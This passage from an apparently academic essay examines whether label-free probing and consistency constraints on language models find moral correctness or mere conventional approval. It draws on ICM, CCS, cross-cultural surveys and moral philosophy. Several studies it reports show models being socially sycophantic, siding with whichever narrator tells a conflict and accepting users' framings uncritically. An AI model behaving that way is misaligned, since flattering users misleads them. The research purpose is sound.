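Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the low scores on utilitarianism to the difficulty of weighing trade-offs and adding up consequences, but the items hardly require either. The model only has to pick the more pleasant of two situations. In one pair, the narrator plays hide-and-seek with a younger brother, who either giggles whenever he is caught or gets tired enough to nap without whining. The prompt is also confusing, because its first question is which statement is "more useful", but the model then has to judge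 which is "more pleasant". A search for coherent labels could label the statements by usefulness and lose accuracy for that reason alone.

They also used ICM to train a reward model, which scores another model's responses during training. They trained a first reward model on 4,000 Norm Bank items labelled by ICM, then used it to label the rest of the roughly 199,000 training examples. The final reward model matched 71.3% to 75.4% of held-out crowd labels, close to the rate for a model trained only on human labels. ICM can thus replace much of the work of collecting crowd judgments, at least when the aim is to predict more of them.

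### The inference to latent moral reasoning

From these results, Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that base models "possess latent moral reasoning capacities". The word "latent" is well supported, because ICM received no labels, so the information needed to sort the items must have been in the models already. Both benchmarks are public, so the models might have seen them during training, but memorisation would probably have made their direct answers more accurate too.

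The evidence for "reasoning" is weaker. The models only assign probabilities to "True" and "False", and they could do this well by recognising which acts people usually condemn. Many Norm Bank items require only this. One example, "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", is about manners.

Every accuracy in these experiments measures agreement with crowd labels about what is moral. Together with the poem experiment, the high scores show that conventional approval, or something that nearly coincides with it on these items, is salient and coherent in base models. This is informative in itself, because base models have not been trained as assistants and the search did not use the crowd labels. But, as with any validation against crowd labels, the scores would have been no higher if the search had found moral correctness instead.

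Alizadeh and colleagues' best reply is that ICM departs from some of the crowd's biases. They tested this on the statements that Jiang and colleagues had used for Delphi, each pairing one of 38 human rights with a social group. Base models were wrong on 11.97% of the statements on average and chat models on 9.85%, compared with 4.1% for ICM. The largest improvements included those for race, appearance and socioeconomic status, and the smallest were for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity.

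This comparison shows that ICM was less biased than the models' direct answers, but not that it was less biased than the crowd. Delphi, which learned from crowd labels, made errors on only 1.3% of these statements. Delphi was a different model with different prompts, so the figures don't show that ICM is more biased than the crowd, but they don't support the claim that it is less biased either.

The wording of the statements is also ambiguous. "People from North Korea have the right to leave any country, including their own" is true as a claim about what everyone is owed but false as a description of what North Korea allows. A model that rejects it may be describing the law correctly, yet the test counts this as bias. When the statements said "should have the right" instead, every model made far fewer errors. Alizadeh and colleagues take this to mean that the models have learned people's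 aspirations. But the new wording also removes the ambiguity and changes some of the expected answers. In the original wording, 7 of the 38 statements are reversed, such as "are held in slavery or servitude", so the expected answer is "False". In the "should" version, the expected answer is always "True", so a model that accepted every statement would get a perfect score.

Mutual predictability could also reduce these errors without any moral insight. If a model affirms a right for 200 groups and denies it for 13, the 13 denials are hard to predict from the other labels, so ICM tends to change them, which moves the labels towards equal rights. But if a model trained on text from 1850 denied the vote to women of most nationalities, the same process would change the few labels that granted it.

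Wen and colleagues' results support the reply better. On TruthfulQA, ICM mostly avoided popular misconceptions. On a task of identifying which of two blog posts a man had written, a model trained on ICM's labels was about 80% accurate, compared with 60% for people. A label-free search can therefore find correct answers to questions that most people get wrong. In both cases, though, the training text contained plenty of evidence for the right answer, and researchers could check the results against known facts.

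A test of moral correctness could start from the cases where ICM and the crowd disagree. They agree on 81% of the Norm Bank sample, which leaves about 385 such cases. People could read the strongest argument for each verdict and judge which verdict was better, without knowing which came from ICM. These judges would usually side with the crowd if ICM's departures were mostly mistakes. If they usually preferred ICM's verdicts, that would mean ICM was doing more than reproducing ordinary opinion with some noise.

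The search might still have picked up the opinion of a more thoughtful population. To check, researchers could rerun it on the same acts with prompts about what particular groups would say, as Mahbub and colleagues did. The reply would gain support if the labels from the neutral prompt matched the considered judgments on cases where the labels for every named group did not. If those labels instead matched the ones for "most Americans", the neutral prompt would probably be eliciting conventional approval. The salience tests in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* give reason to expect the second outcome, because a relative of ICM that uses less compute was among the methods that followed political leaning instead of accuracy.

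### Probing statements of opposite polarity

In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) trained CCS probes on activations from pairs of statements, one they classed as harmful and one they classed as safe, and measured whether the probes treated the two as opposites.

One dataset has 622 pairs, each with a harmful and a safe statement. Some pairs are direct negations, and others are separate statements about the same subject, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". Another dataset has 625 pairs that differ only by negation. About half of the harmful statements and half of the safe ones contain "not", so the word alone doesn't identify the harmful statement. A control dataset replaces "not" with the meaningless string "ttt".

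Each statement appears once with "Yes" and once with "No", which gives four probe outputs per pair. Let S⁺ and S⁻ be the outputs for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and H⁺ and H⁻ the outputs for the harmful one. The two measures are:

- polar consistency = ½[(S⁺ − H⁻)² + (S⁻ − H⁺)²] × sign(S⁺ − H⁺) × sign(H⁻ − S⁻)
- contradiction index = S⁺H⁺ + S⁻H⁻

Polar consistency is close to zero when the probe accepts one statement and rejects the other. It is negative when the probe favours different statements in the "Yes" and "No" versions. It is also zero if all four outputs are 0.5, so Sadiekh and colleagues added the contradiction index, which is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both.

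| Probe | S⁺, S⁻ | H⁺, H⁻ | Polar consistency | Contradiction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the safe statement | 0.92, 0.08 | 0.11, 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Accepts the harmful statement | 0.11, 0.89 | 0.92, 0.08 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Accepts both | 0.85, 0.15 | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.77 |

Swapping the outputs for the safe and harmful statements leaves both measures unchanged, so a probe that consistently accepted prejudiced claims would score as well as one that consistently rejected them. To distinguish the two, Sadiekh and colleagues also measured how accurately the probes separated safe from harmful statements, which depends on the researchers' own classification of the statements.

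They tested 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. On the two main datasets, accuracy reached 75% in 28% of the layers of the larger models (at least 2 billion parameters) but in only 1.6% of the layers of the smaller ones. In the larger models, polar consistency differed by only 0.030 between the two main datasets, and the contradiction index by only 0.073. Replacing "not" with "ttt" changed them by 0.274 and 0.322. The probes were therefore responding to the meaning of the negation, not just to an extra word. A probe for truth, approval or pleasantness would respond to it too, since "Women are effective leaders in many fields" is true, widely accepted and kinder than its negation.

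Models trained further, either to follow instructions or for tasks such as detecting hate speech, separated the statements more accurately and had lower contradiction indices. Sadiekh and colleagues interpret this as better internal alignment. The same result would also be expected if the training had taught the models more thoroughly which statements their developers approve of.

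## Whether moral consistency constraints can single out correctness

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) requires only that a probe give opposite answers to a question and its negation, which a probe for approval can do as well as a probe for correctness. But moral claims are also logically related in other ways. For example, if theft is worse than lying and lying is worse than rudeness, then theft is worse than rudeness. A researcher could add such constraints to the training objective, hoping that moral correctness satisfies all of them and conventional approval does not.

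### Constraints as penalties

Let p(X) be the probability that the probe assigns to a claim X. Each constraint becomes a term that is zero when the probe satisfies the constraint and grows with the violation. The researcher weights each term and adds it to the CCS loss.

| Constraint | Penalty | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| "Worse than" is transitive | max(0, p(a is worse than b) + p(b is worse than c) − 1 − p(a is worse than c))² | 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.49 |
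| No act is both required and forbidden | max(0, p(a is required) + p(a is forbidden) − 1)² | 0.8 and 0.7 give 0.25 |
| Like cases get like verdicts | [p(a is wrong) − p(b is wrong)]² | 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.64 |
| It doesn't matter who is in which role | [p(a is wrong) − p(a is wrong with the roles exchanged)]² | 0.8 and 0.3 give 0.25 |
| Principles agree with cases | max(0, p(principle) − p(verdict that follows from it))² | 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.49 |

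The transitivity penalty subtracts 1 because, if two claims each have a probability of 0.9, the probability that both are true is at least 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. The claim that follows from them must be at least that probable, so a probe that gives it 0.1 is too low by at least 0.7.

Researchers have already trained models with terms of this kind. Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models*, extended CCS from yes-or-no questions to rankings, and their probes did at least as well as prompting. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (2019) turned symmetry and transitivity into training losses for a model that judges how two sentences are related. Accuracy on labelled tests held up, but the model answered "neutral" almost twice as often on the examples for symmetry. A moral probe could similarly avoid all five penalties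 by giving every claim a probability of 0.5, so the objective still needs the CCS term that rewards confidence.

Philosophers dispute some of these constraints. Larry Temkin has argued that "better than" is not transitive, and others think that people can face real dilemmas, in which they do wrong whatever they choose. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) collected 156 apparent dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic solver to check that the character could fulfil either of two duties but not both. If both duties still bind the character, fulfilling either one is both required and forbidden, and the penalty would count against a correct probe.

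### How many codes survive

A small example shows how much such constraints can exclude. In the late eighteenth century, Algiers enslaved sailors from captured American ships. Take four claims:

- A: A woman in Algiers was right to hide an American sailor who had escaped slavery there.
- B: A woman in Ohio was right to hide a man who had escaped slavery in Kentucky.
- C: People must obey every law.
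- D: People in Ohio must obey the Fugitive Slave Act.

Each of the four claims can be true or false, so there are 2⁴ = 16 labellings. Treating A and B as like cases leaves 8. C implies D, because the Act was a law, which excludes one of the four ways to label C and D and leaves 2 × 3 = 6. The Act also forbade what the woman in Ohio did, so B and D cannot both be true, which removes two more labellings and leaves 4.

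| Moral code | A | B | C | D | Survives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abolitionist | True | True | False | False | Yes |
| Strict obedience to the law | False | False | True | True | Yes |
| Charleston opinion, made consistent | False | False | False | True | Yes |
| Hiding is wrong, but not because of the Act | False | False | False | False | Yes |
| Charleston opinion in 1850 | True | False | False | True | No |

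Respectable people in Charleston would probably have admired the woman who hid the sailor and condemned the woman in Ohio. They wanted Ohio to obey the Fugitive Slave Act, although South Carolina had declared federal tariffs void in 1832. The constraints exclude this popular code because its answers to A and B differ, but changing only its verdict in the sailor case makes it consistent. The abolitionist code, which almost all readers now share, also satisfies the constraints.

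*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) gives each constraint an informativeness score, which is 1.0 for negation and 0.193 for transitivity. These scores match the number of bits each constraint supplies. Negation halves the number of possible labellings, so it supplies 1 bit. A transitivity rule excludes one of the eight ways to label its three claims, so it supplies log₂(8/7) ≈ 0.193 bits. In the example, settling the four claims takes 4 bits, and the three constraints supply 2.

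Many weak rules can together exclude most possible labellings. Seven kinds of wrongdoing form 21 pairs, so there are 2²¹ = 2,097,152 ways to label which member of each pair is worse. Only 7! = 5,040 of these are consistent rankings, so transitivity excludes 99.8%. However, the reverse of a consistent ranking is also consistent, so transitivity would not penalize a probe that ranked all seven in exactly the wrong order.

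Many of the codes in these counts matter little because, as with CCS, the constraints only need to exclude alternatives that the model represents, such as the opinions of a population or a character.

### Reformers and reflective equilibrium

Reformers have long used conflicts like the one between A and B. In 1790, Benjamin Franklin answered a congressman's defence of slavery with a parody in which an Algerian official uses much the same arguments to defend enslaving Christians. Frederick Douglass pointed out in 1852 that Virginia had 72 crimes for which a Black man could be put to death, but only two of them carried that penalty for a white man. He argued that punishing enslaved people at all meant admitting that they were responsible human beings. In a private note from the 1850s, Abraham Lincoln reasoned that if lighter-skinned people may enslave darker-skinned ones, a slaveholder could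 be enslaved by the first person he met with fairer skin.

If public opinion contains many such conflicts, a probe that has to avoid them cannot fully reproduce it. This is the main argument for constraints, and it has support in moral philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the method that John Rawls proposed, in which people adjust their principles and their judgments of cases until the two agree. They start from considered judgments, which they make when they are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain. They may then drop a principle because it has a terrible consequence, or change a judgment because a principle is convincing.

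A constrained probe can at most carry out the narrow version of reflective equilibrium. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* describes this as finding a small set of principles that unifies a person's existing judgments and extends them to cases the person was unsure about. Rawls preferred a wide version, in which people also consider rival principles, the arguments for them and relevant theories from other fields. Training a probe doesn't do this, because it changes the probe's verdicts whenever that lowers the loss rather than in response to arguments.

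The difference matters when something has to give way. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on Charleston's labels, with A true and B false, and adds the penalty for like cases with weight λ. Ignoring the other terms, the loss is

(p(A) − 1)² + p(B)² + λ[p(A) − p(B)]².

With λ = 1, the loss is lowest at p(A) = 0.67 and p(B) = 0.33. With λ = 10, it is lowest at 0.52 and 0.48. The penalty moves both probabilities towards 0.5 without favouring either verdict. If the training data contains three cases like B for each case like A, and λ is very large, all four probabilities settle near 0.25, so the probe classifies both women's actions as wrong.

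Franklin expected his readers to resolve the conflict the other way, because they were surer that enslaving Americans was wrong than that enslaving Africans was right. But George Fitzhugh, a Virginia writer, argued in the 1850s that slavery was good for workers of every race. A probe that tracked Fitzhugh's opinions could satisfy a constraint that Charleston's opinion violates, even though it would be further from the abolitionist position.

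Giving more weight to confident judgments would help only if people were confident about the right things. Rawls suggested discarding hesitant judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates an objection to this with the example of someone who has far-right commitments and feels only a vague attraction to equality and liberty. Discarding that person's hesitant judgments removes the ones most likely to change their mind. A probe could fail in the same way if its confident outputs on disputed cases shifted its uncertain ones to match.

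### Consistency without better judgment

Tests of models' written answers suggest that there are many inconsistencies for the constraints to correct. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, had five models choose the morally worse of two acts, drawn from seven kinds of violation, such as physical harm and disloyalty. They used six levels of severity and both orders of presentation, giving 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all.

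In 36 of the 60 sets, the options the model favoured in each pair all fit a single ranking. The number fell to 8 when the model also had to give each favoured option a probability of at least 90%. Reversing the order of the two acts changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

Averaging hid most of this. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, each with physical harm first and disloyalty last. But the average rankings of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok didn't match the ranking from any of their individual sets. A moral probe trained on many prompts at once could give the same false appearance of consistency, so the researcher would need to check the transitivity penalty separately for each kind of prompt.

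Models also often violate the constraint on roles. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) gives the example of a person who is angry at their mother for going out for drinks without making dinner. A model that sides with the child when the child tells the story, and with the mother when she tells it, judges inconsistently. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that changing the narrator's perspective changed models' verdicts on the same conflict.

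A model can become more consistent in one way without becoming much more consistent in others. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to argue about moral dilemmas, rewarding the arguments that the model itself judged better. After training, reversing the two options in ambiguous dilemmas changed 6.6% of its verdicts, down from 14.3%. But it still sided with both narrators in 44.0% of conflicts, down from 45.3%, and its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

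The reward did not penalize siding with both narrators, so the result does not show that such a penalty would fail. Four worked examples chosen for the purpose reduced the figure to 26.8% without any training, but they also made the model far more likely to accept a user's description of the situation without question. A researcher would therefore have to impose and test each constraint separately, and satisfying all of them would still not show that the verdicts were correct.

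### Coherent eccentrics and simulated theorists

Philosophers have described people who would pass every consistency test and still seem badly wrong. Sharon Street calls them ideally coherent eccentrics. Allan Gibbard's example is a Caligula who judges that he has reason to torture people for fun. He knows all the relevant facts, is imaginative, and has no conflict among his values.

The constraint on roles excludes Caligula if he objects to others torturing him for their amusement, but not someone who accepts such treatment. The philosopher R. M. Hare discussed a similar fanatic, a Nazi who would agree to his own death if he turned out to be Jewish.

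The implications of Caligula's case depend on what moral correctness is. For a moral realist, he is consistent but mistaken, so consistency constraints alone cannot identify correctness. *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity* (Hopster, 2017) explains Street's opposing view, that a judgment is correct for a person if it withstands scrutiny from that person's whole set of values, together with the facts. On this view, Caligula's judgment is correct for Caligula. The constraints then help identify correctness, but only once somebody has specified whose values the probe should track, since a language model can represent the values of many people.

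Hopster proposes that a moral judgment is more objective when it follows from more varied sets of values. A researcher could apply this to a probe by looking for verdicts that all the surviving codes share. The small example has no such verdicts, because each of the four claims is true in at least one surviving code and false in another. With more claims and fewer surviving codes, some verdicts might be shared, but a single code that approves of torture for fun, such as Caligula's, would be enough to rule out the verdict that it is wrong. Excluding that code as too eccentric would require a moral judgment or an appeal to what most people think.

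The blog post *moral lottery* (2011) compares Street's argument to a lottery and objects that, although every ticket is equally likely to win, we need not think every coherent moral system equally likely to be true. This is a reasonable defence of a realist who is confident that Caligula is wrong. It helps much less with a probe, because preferring some consistent codes over others is an additional moral assumption, and the researcher needs a source for it.

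Simulated characters are a more practical problem than Caligula. Farquhar and colleagues expect that further consistency requirements would exclude trivial distractors, such as the words "Banana" and "Shed", but not a character's beliefs, which satisfy the same requirements. This problem may be worse for morality than they suggest. Ordinary people's moral opinions are much less consistent than those of a utilitarian philosopher or a strict Kantian, so adding constraints could move a probe from public opinion to that of a simulated moral theorist. Theorists of different schools disagree about many cases, yet each could have a consistency penalty near zero.

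### Which cases are alike

In the small example, the researcher decided that hiding the sailor and hiding the man were like cases. A defender of Charleston's opinion would have denied this. The US Constitution required states to return people who had escaped slavery, but it had no provision about Algiers. Many defenders of slavery would also have said that race made a difference. Abolitionists replied that neither the law nor the man's race could make it wrong to help him. The moral question is whether those differences matter, so a researcher who requires the same verdict in both cases has already taken a side.

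Requiring A and B to have the same answer has the same effect as labeling B. If nearly everyone agrees that A is true, the constraint makes the probe classify B as true too. The probe will then match the abolitionists' verdict on the woman in Ohio, but only because the researcher supplied that verdict through the constraint.

Derek Parfit imagined someone who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays, and who will choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on a Wednesday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses several ways to understand this person. On one of them, his values change at midnight, so on Tuesday he regrets what he arranged on Monday. If his values are stable, however, his verdicts may contain no contradiction. To exclude them, the researcher has to assume that the day of the week makes no difference to how much pain matters, which nearly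 everyone would accept but which does not follow from logic alone.

Researchers who test models for consistency have to make similar decisions. Wasson and colleagues treat any effect of presentation order as a fault, but leave moral experts to decide whether a ranking should change with the severity of the acts. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, asked three models to answer sets of three related questions from the standpoint of a single ethical theory, then translated the answers into statements about what is obligatory, permissible or forbidden. For some scenarios, up to 78% of answer pairs were contradictory. The researchers call the scenarios in a set morally equivalent, but also varied the questions to reflect "slightly different moral tensions", so some of the differences between answers may have been justified.

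*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* reports a case that is harder to classify. The researchers replaced a post's closing question about whether the narrator was at fault with "I don't think I did anything wrong here". Three of the four models then switched from saying that nobody was at fault to blaming the narrator. If fault depends only on what the narrator did during the conflict, the new ending should not have affected the verdict, and these models were inconsistent. But someone who thinks that a lack of remorse is also a fault could defend the new verdict.

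A researcher can avoid these disputes by tying cases only when they differ in details that nobody thinks matter, such as word order or names. Wen and colleagues were similarly cautious with internal coherence maximization (ICM). They note that detailed consistency is hard to specify, and they use only simple rules, such as that two different answers to a mathematics problem cannot both be true. Such ties are safe, but they would not have excluded Charleston's opinion.

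Defenders of reflective equilibrium argue instead that people should decide what counts as consistent as part of reflection. That may be right for people, but a consistency penalty has to be fixed before training starts.

Lincoln's argument suggests a better option. He applied the slaveholder's own principle to a new case, so he did not need to persuade the slaveholder that two cases were alike. A researcher could do the same by collecting principles and verdicts from one population and penalising conflicts between them. Then nobody outside that population decides which differences matter.

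The slaveholder can still amend the principle to refer to African descent instead of skin shade, and then Lincoln's example no longer applies. With enough exceptions, a principle can fit any set of verdicts, and the penalty disappears. The researcher therefore has to limit the number of principles and exceptions. This makes the constraint much stronger, but a principle that is simple in one vocabulary may need many exceptions in another. For a probe, the choice of vocabulary would partly depend on which concepts are prominent in the model's activations, and those concepts come from text people wrote.

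### Raw approval and systematised approval

Despite these objections, the constraints could at least distinguish raw approval, which is what a population says about each case, from systematised approval, which is what it would say after making those verdicts consistent with the principles it accepts. A probe that tracked systematised approval could still give wrong moral verdicts, but it would do more than predict survey answers.

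Requiring consistency under negation and ruling out acts that are both required and forbidden would do little to single out correctness, because people seldom break these rules within a single question. Requiring that judgments not depend on presentation order or the narrator removes errors that hardly anyone would defend, but it would not remove a prejudice that people hold firmly however the question is put.

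Transitivity might seem equally unhelpful, since Wasson and colleagues cite research that found people's moral judgments to be transitive. But the majority can be inconsistent even if each person is not. Suppose there are three equal groups, who rank three wrongs from worst to least bad:

- theft, betrayal, desecration
- betrayal, desecration, theft
- desecration, theft, betrayal

Suppose two thirds of people think theft is worse than betrayal, two thirds think betrayal is worse than desecration, and two thirds think desecration is worse than theft. A probe that reported each majority verdict with a probability of 0.9 would receive a penalty of 0.49. A probe that reported the share of people who hold each view would receive no penalty, because ⅔ + ⅔ − 1 = ⅓, which is the share who think theft is worse than desecration. Transitivity can therefore rule out a probe for majority verdicts, but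 not a probe for how opinion is divided.

Agreement between principles and cases is the most promising constraint for singling out correctness, provided that both come from the same population and the researcher limits the exceptions. Requiring the same verdict on like cases can also help if the population accepts in general terms that the cases are alike, for example by agreeing that it makes no moral difference which country someone is enslaved in.

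To test this, a researcher could survey people about general principles and several hundred acts, and set aside the acts on which their verdicts conflict with their principles. The researcher would then train two probes on the remaining acts, one with the penalty and one without. On the acts set aside, a probe for raw approval should match people's verdicts. If the penalised probe more often matched their principles, on subjects its training had not covered, that would be evidence that the model represents something closer to systematised approval.

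People who define correctness as what we would approve of under ideal conditions could count that as progress towards correctness, since consistency is one of those conditions. Moral realists would also have to ask whether the principles are true. If the population endorsed Fitzhugh's principles, favoring those principles would move the probe further from the truth.

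## Variation between cultures and between historical periods as a test

Consistency constraints apply to judgments within a single population. Researchers can also compare populations, since people in different countries and centuries have disagreed about divorce, slavery and the beating of children. If a probe tracks local approval, its output for such acts should change with the language of the text, the country it mentions or the period it comes from, whereas a probe that tracks moral correctness should give the same output for an act whether or not the surrounding society approves of it.

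### Why a fixed verdict is not enough

Suppose most people in one country accept divorce and most people in another condemn it. A researcher gives a model the same story about a divorcing couple, set first in one country and then in the other, and the probe's score does not change. This result rules out a probe that follows local approval, but several other kinds of probe would give the same result.

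| What the probe tracks | Acts that all societies judge alike | Acts that societies judge differently |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in the society described | Same verdict everywhere | Verdict follows local opinion |
| Approval among the people who wrote most of the training text | Same verdict everywhere | Same verdict everywhere, matching those writers |
| How harmful the act sounds | Same verdict everywhere | Same verdict everywhere, matching the harm described |
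| Correctness | Same verdict everywhere | Same verdict everywhere, even against most opinion |

Acts that all societies judge alike cannot show whether a probe tracks moral correctness or conventional approval. If a probe gives the same verdict on a disputed act across cultures and periods, that could be because English text dominates most training data. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites research suggesting that such data can skew models towards Western values, perhaps in multilingual settings too. A probe that detects harm in general would also give the same verdict across languages, because strangling someone is harmful whichever language describes it.

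If a probe's output changes between cultures or periods, the probe could be detecting either conventional approval or moral correctness. Leaving an elderly parent to live alone may be neglect in a place without pensions or nurses and harmless in a place with both, so a probe for correctness should sometimes respond to the setting. Some philosophers also hold that right and wrong depend on a society's own practices, in which case correctness varies between societies.

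### One moral direction in five languages

Schramowski and colleagues had found a moral direction in BERT. *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2022) applied their method to Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English and German. Hämmerl and colleagues machine-translated the verbs and template questions, then computed a direction for each language in both XLM-R, which had learned from text in many languages, and a model that had learned from that language alone. Before computing the directions, they trained all the models to judge how two sentences are related, because without this step most of the directions matched human ratings poorly.

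| Language | Match with human ratings, XLM-R | Match with human ratings, single-language model | Match with English scores, XLM-R | Match with English scores, single-language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.86 | 0.86 | – | – |
| Arabic | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Chinese | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Czech | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| German | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

XLM-R scored the same acts in much the same way across languages. The lowest correlation between any two languages was 0.78, for Arabic and Czech.

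A probe for correctness would produce this result, but a probe for local approval probably would too. The test statements came from Schramowski and colleagues, who had not designed them to reveal cultural differences, and many were as uncontroversial as "You should not kill people". The human ratings came from a single study of English speakers, so the figure of 0.77 for Arabic measures how well the Arabic scores match the opinions of those English speakers, not those of Arabic speakers.

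Some of the agreement may come from English. German and Chinese scores were closer to the English ones in XLM-R than in the single-language models, but Arabic and Czech scores were not. Hämmerl and colleagues also tested a version of XLM-R already trained to give a sentence and its translation similar vectors. Its scores in different languages correlated more highly with each other than any model's scores did with the human ratings. Hämmerl and colleagues conclude that this training more or less removes cultural differences. A researcher who finds the same verdict across languages should therefore check whether the model's developers trained it this way.

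The differences between languages also did not look like differences in local approval. Hämmerl and colleagues scored the same film subtitles in two languages and read the pairs with the largest gaps. XLM-R gave "Pure poison" −0.69 in English and 0.65 in German, probably because the German word for poison is "Gift". It gave "I'll strangle you!" −0.62 in English and 0.90 in German, for no obvious reason. A researcher who saw only the scores might have mistaken these gaps for cultural differences.

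Hämmerl and colleagues also gave the models a moral foundations questionnaire and compared the results with answers from people in Germany, the Czech Republic, the United States and China. In the three Western countries, people's answers seemed to differ more by political view than by nationality, and the Chinese respondents resembled Western conservatives. No model reproduced the average human pattern for any country. The researchers conclude that the models have a general sense of right and wrong, and that the differences between languages do not correspond to differences in human opinion.

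### National surveys as a yardstick

To find out whether a model's verdict follows local approval, researchers need to know what people in each place approve of. The usual source is the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries how justifiable they find things like divorce, abortion and political violence. *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (Ramezani and Xu, 2023) uses its data on 19 topics from 55 countries, and a smaller Pew Research Center survey of eight topics in 40 countries.

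They put the country into the prompt, as in "In Egypt getting a divorce is…", and compared the model's probabilities for opposite endings:

score = log [P(positive ending) ÷ P(negative ending)]

If a model gives "right" a probability of 2% and "wrong" a probability of 4%, the score is log 0.5, or −0.69. Ramezani and Xu averaged the scores from five pairs of endings.

GPT-3's scores correlated at 0.85 with English speakers' ratings of mostly uncontroversial acts when the prompt named no country. When the prompt did name one, the scores correlated at 0.41 with the World Values Survey and 0.50 with the Pew survey. The moral direction in Sentence-BERT, which had correlated at 0.79 with the English speakers' ratings, also did much worse when the prompt named a country.

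Even 0.41 may overstate how much GPT-3 responded to the country. Ramezani and Xu calculated one correlation over 1,028 combinations of country and topic, and some topics are unpopular everywhere. In an invented example, people in two countries rate stealing at −0.8, but they rate divorce at 0 in one country and 0.6 in the other. A model that gives stealing −0.8 and divorce 0.3 for both countries would have a correlation of 0.93 with these ratings. To see whether a model responds to the country, researchers have to compare countries within each topic.

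GPT-3 rated political violence, the death penalty and a man beating his wife as more acceptable in countries outside the rich West than people there did. It rated homosexuality, divorce and sex before marriage as less acceptable in rich Western countries than people there did. Ramezani and Xu suggest that some of the English text about a country's morals may come from outsiders. When a model's verdict changes with the country, it may therefore reflect outsiders' stereotyped opinions rather than local ones.

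Training on survey answers made GPT-2 far more responsive to national opinion. The correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.83 for combinations of country and topic that the model had not seen, from 0.23 to 0.76 for new countries, and from 0.29 to 0.51 for new topics. But on prompts that named no country, the correlation with English speakers' ratings fell from 0.80 to between 0.70 and 0.72, so the training had apparently also changed the model's default ratings.

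Later studies of models' answers use the same measure. For example, *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tests GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models on 101 questions based on the World Values Survey. This measure has limits. A country's average rating of divorce is near zero if everyone is lukewarm about it, but also if half the population strongly approves and half strongly disapproves. A country can also contain several cultures. Most importantly, a survey can show that a probe differs from local opinion, but not whether the probe or the local population is right.

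### Language, nationality and the dominance of English

Changing the language of a text may change which population's opinion the model represents, but it also changes how well the model understands the text. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two effects in 13 open-weight models and six languages. The models' moral judgments differed considerably between languages. But their answers to English prompts generally matched people's judgments best, even when those judgments came from Chinese sources or from native speakers of each language. If Chinese prompts had simply given the models a Chinese standpoint, the answers to them should have matched Chinese judgments better than the answers to English prompts did.

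*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) varies language and nationality separately. It gives Chinese and American models moral questionnaires in Chinese and English, tells the models that they are Chinese citizens, American citizens or neither, and compares their answers with those of people in both countries. The main result, stated in the subtitle, is that "U.S. Values Persist in Chinese LLMs". A probe that gives the same verdicts in Chinese and American models may therefore be tracking American opinion in both.

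The language a model reasons in also affects its judgments. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, gave 13 models dilemmas in English or Chinese and told them to reason in either the same language or the other one. The language of the reasoning accounted for about twice as much of the variation in judgments as the language of the dilemma did. A probe that reads activations at the end of the dilemma, before the model has written anything, could therefore miss much of the effect of language.

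### A shared moral subspace in English and Chinese

Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Straight and Narrow*, compared English and Chinese inside Llama 3.1. They used a dictionary of moral words in each language. The Chinese dictionary included concepts such as filial piety and was not a translation of the English one. Gemini 3 Pro used these words to write pairs of sentences that share an opening. One pair opens at an animal shelter, where the narrator either volunteers out of compassion or ignores the animals out of apathy.

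The five original moral foundations, each with a virtue and a vice, gave ten categories. A single probe for all ten was right 65.6% of the time at its best layer. Hu and colleagues then trained a separate probe for each category in each language, to tell that category from the other nine, and tested it on the other language. For each category they calculated

δ = accuracy of the English probe on Chinese − accuracy of the Chinese probe on English.

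| Category | δ | Which probes carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.28 | Mainly Chinese to English |
| Betrayal | −0.29 | Mainly Chinese to English |
| Respect for authority | 0.22 | Mainly English to Chinese |
| Sanctity | 0.30 | Mainly English to Chinese |
| Degradation | Near 0 | Both, well |
| Cheating, loyalty, subversion | Near 0 | Both, poorly |

Hu and colleagues describe the result as a "shared yet different moral subspace". They suggest that the Chinese representation of care includes the Confucian virtue of *ren*, which covers benevolence and leadership as well as avoiding harm. A probe for this broader concept would detect English examples of care, but a probe for the narrower English concept would miss many Chinese examples.

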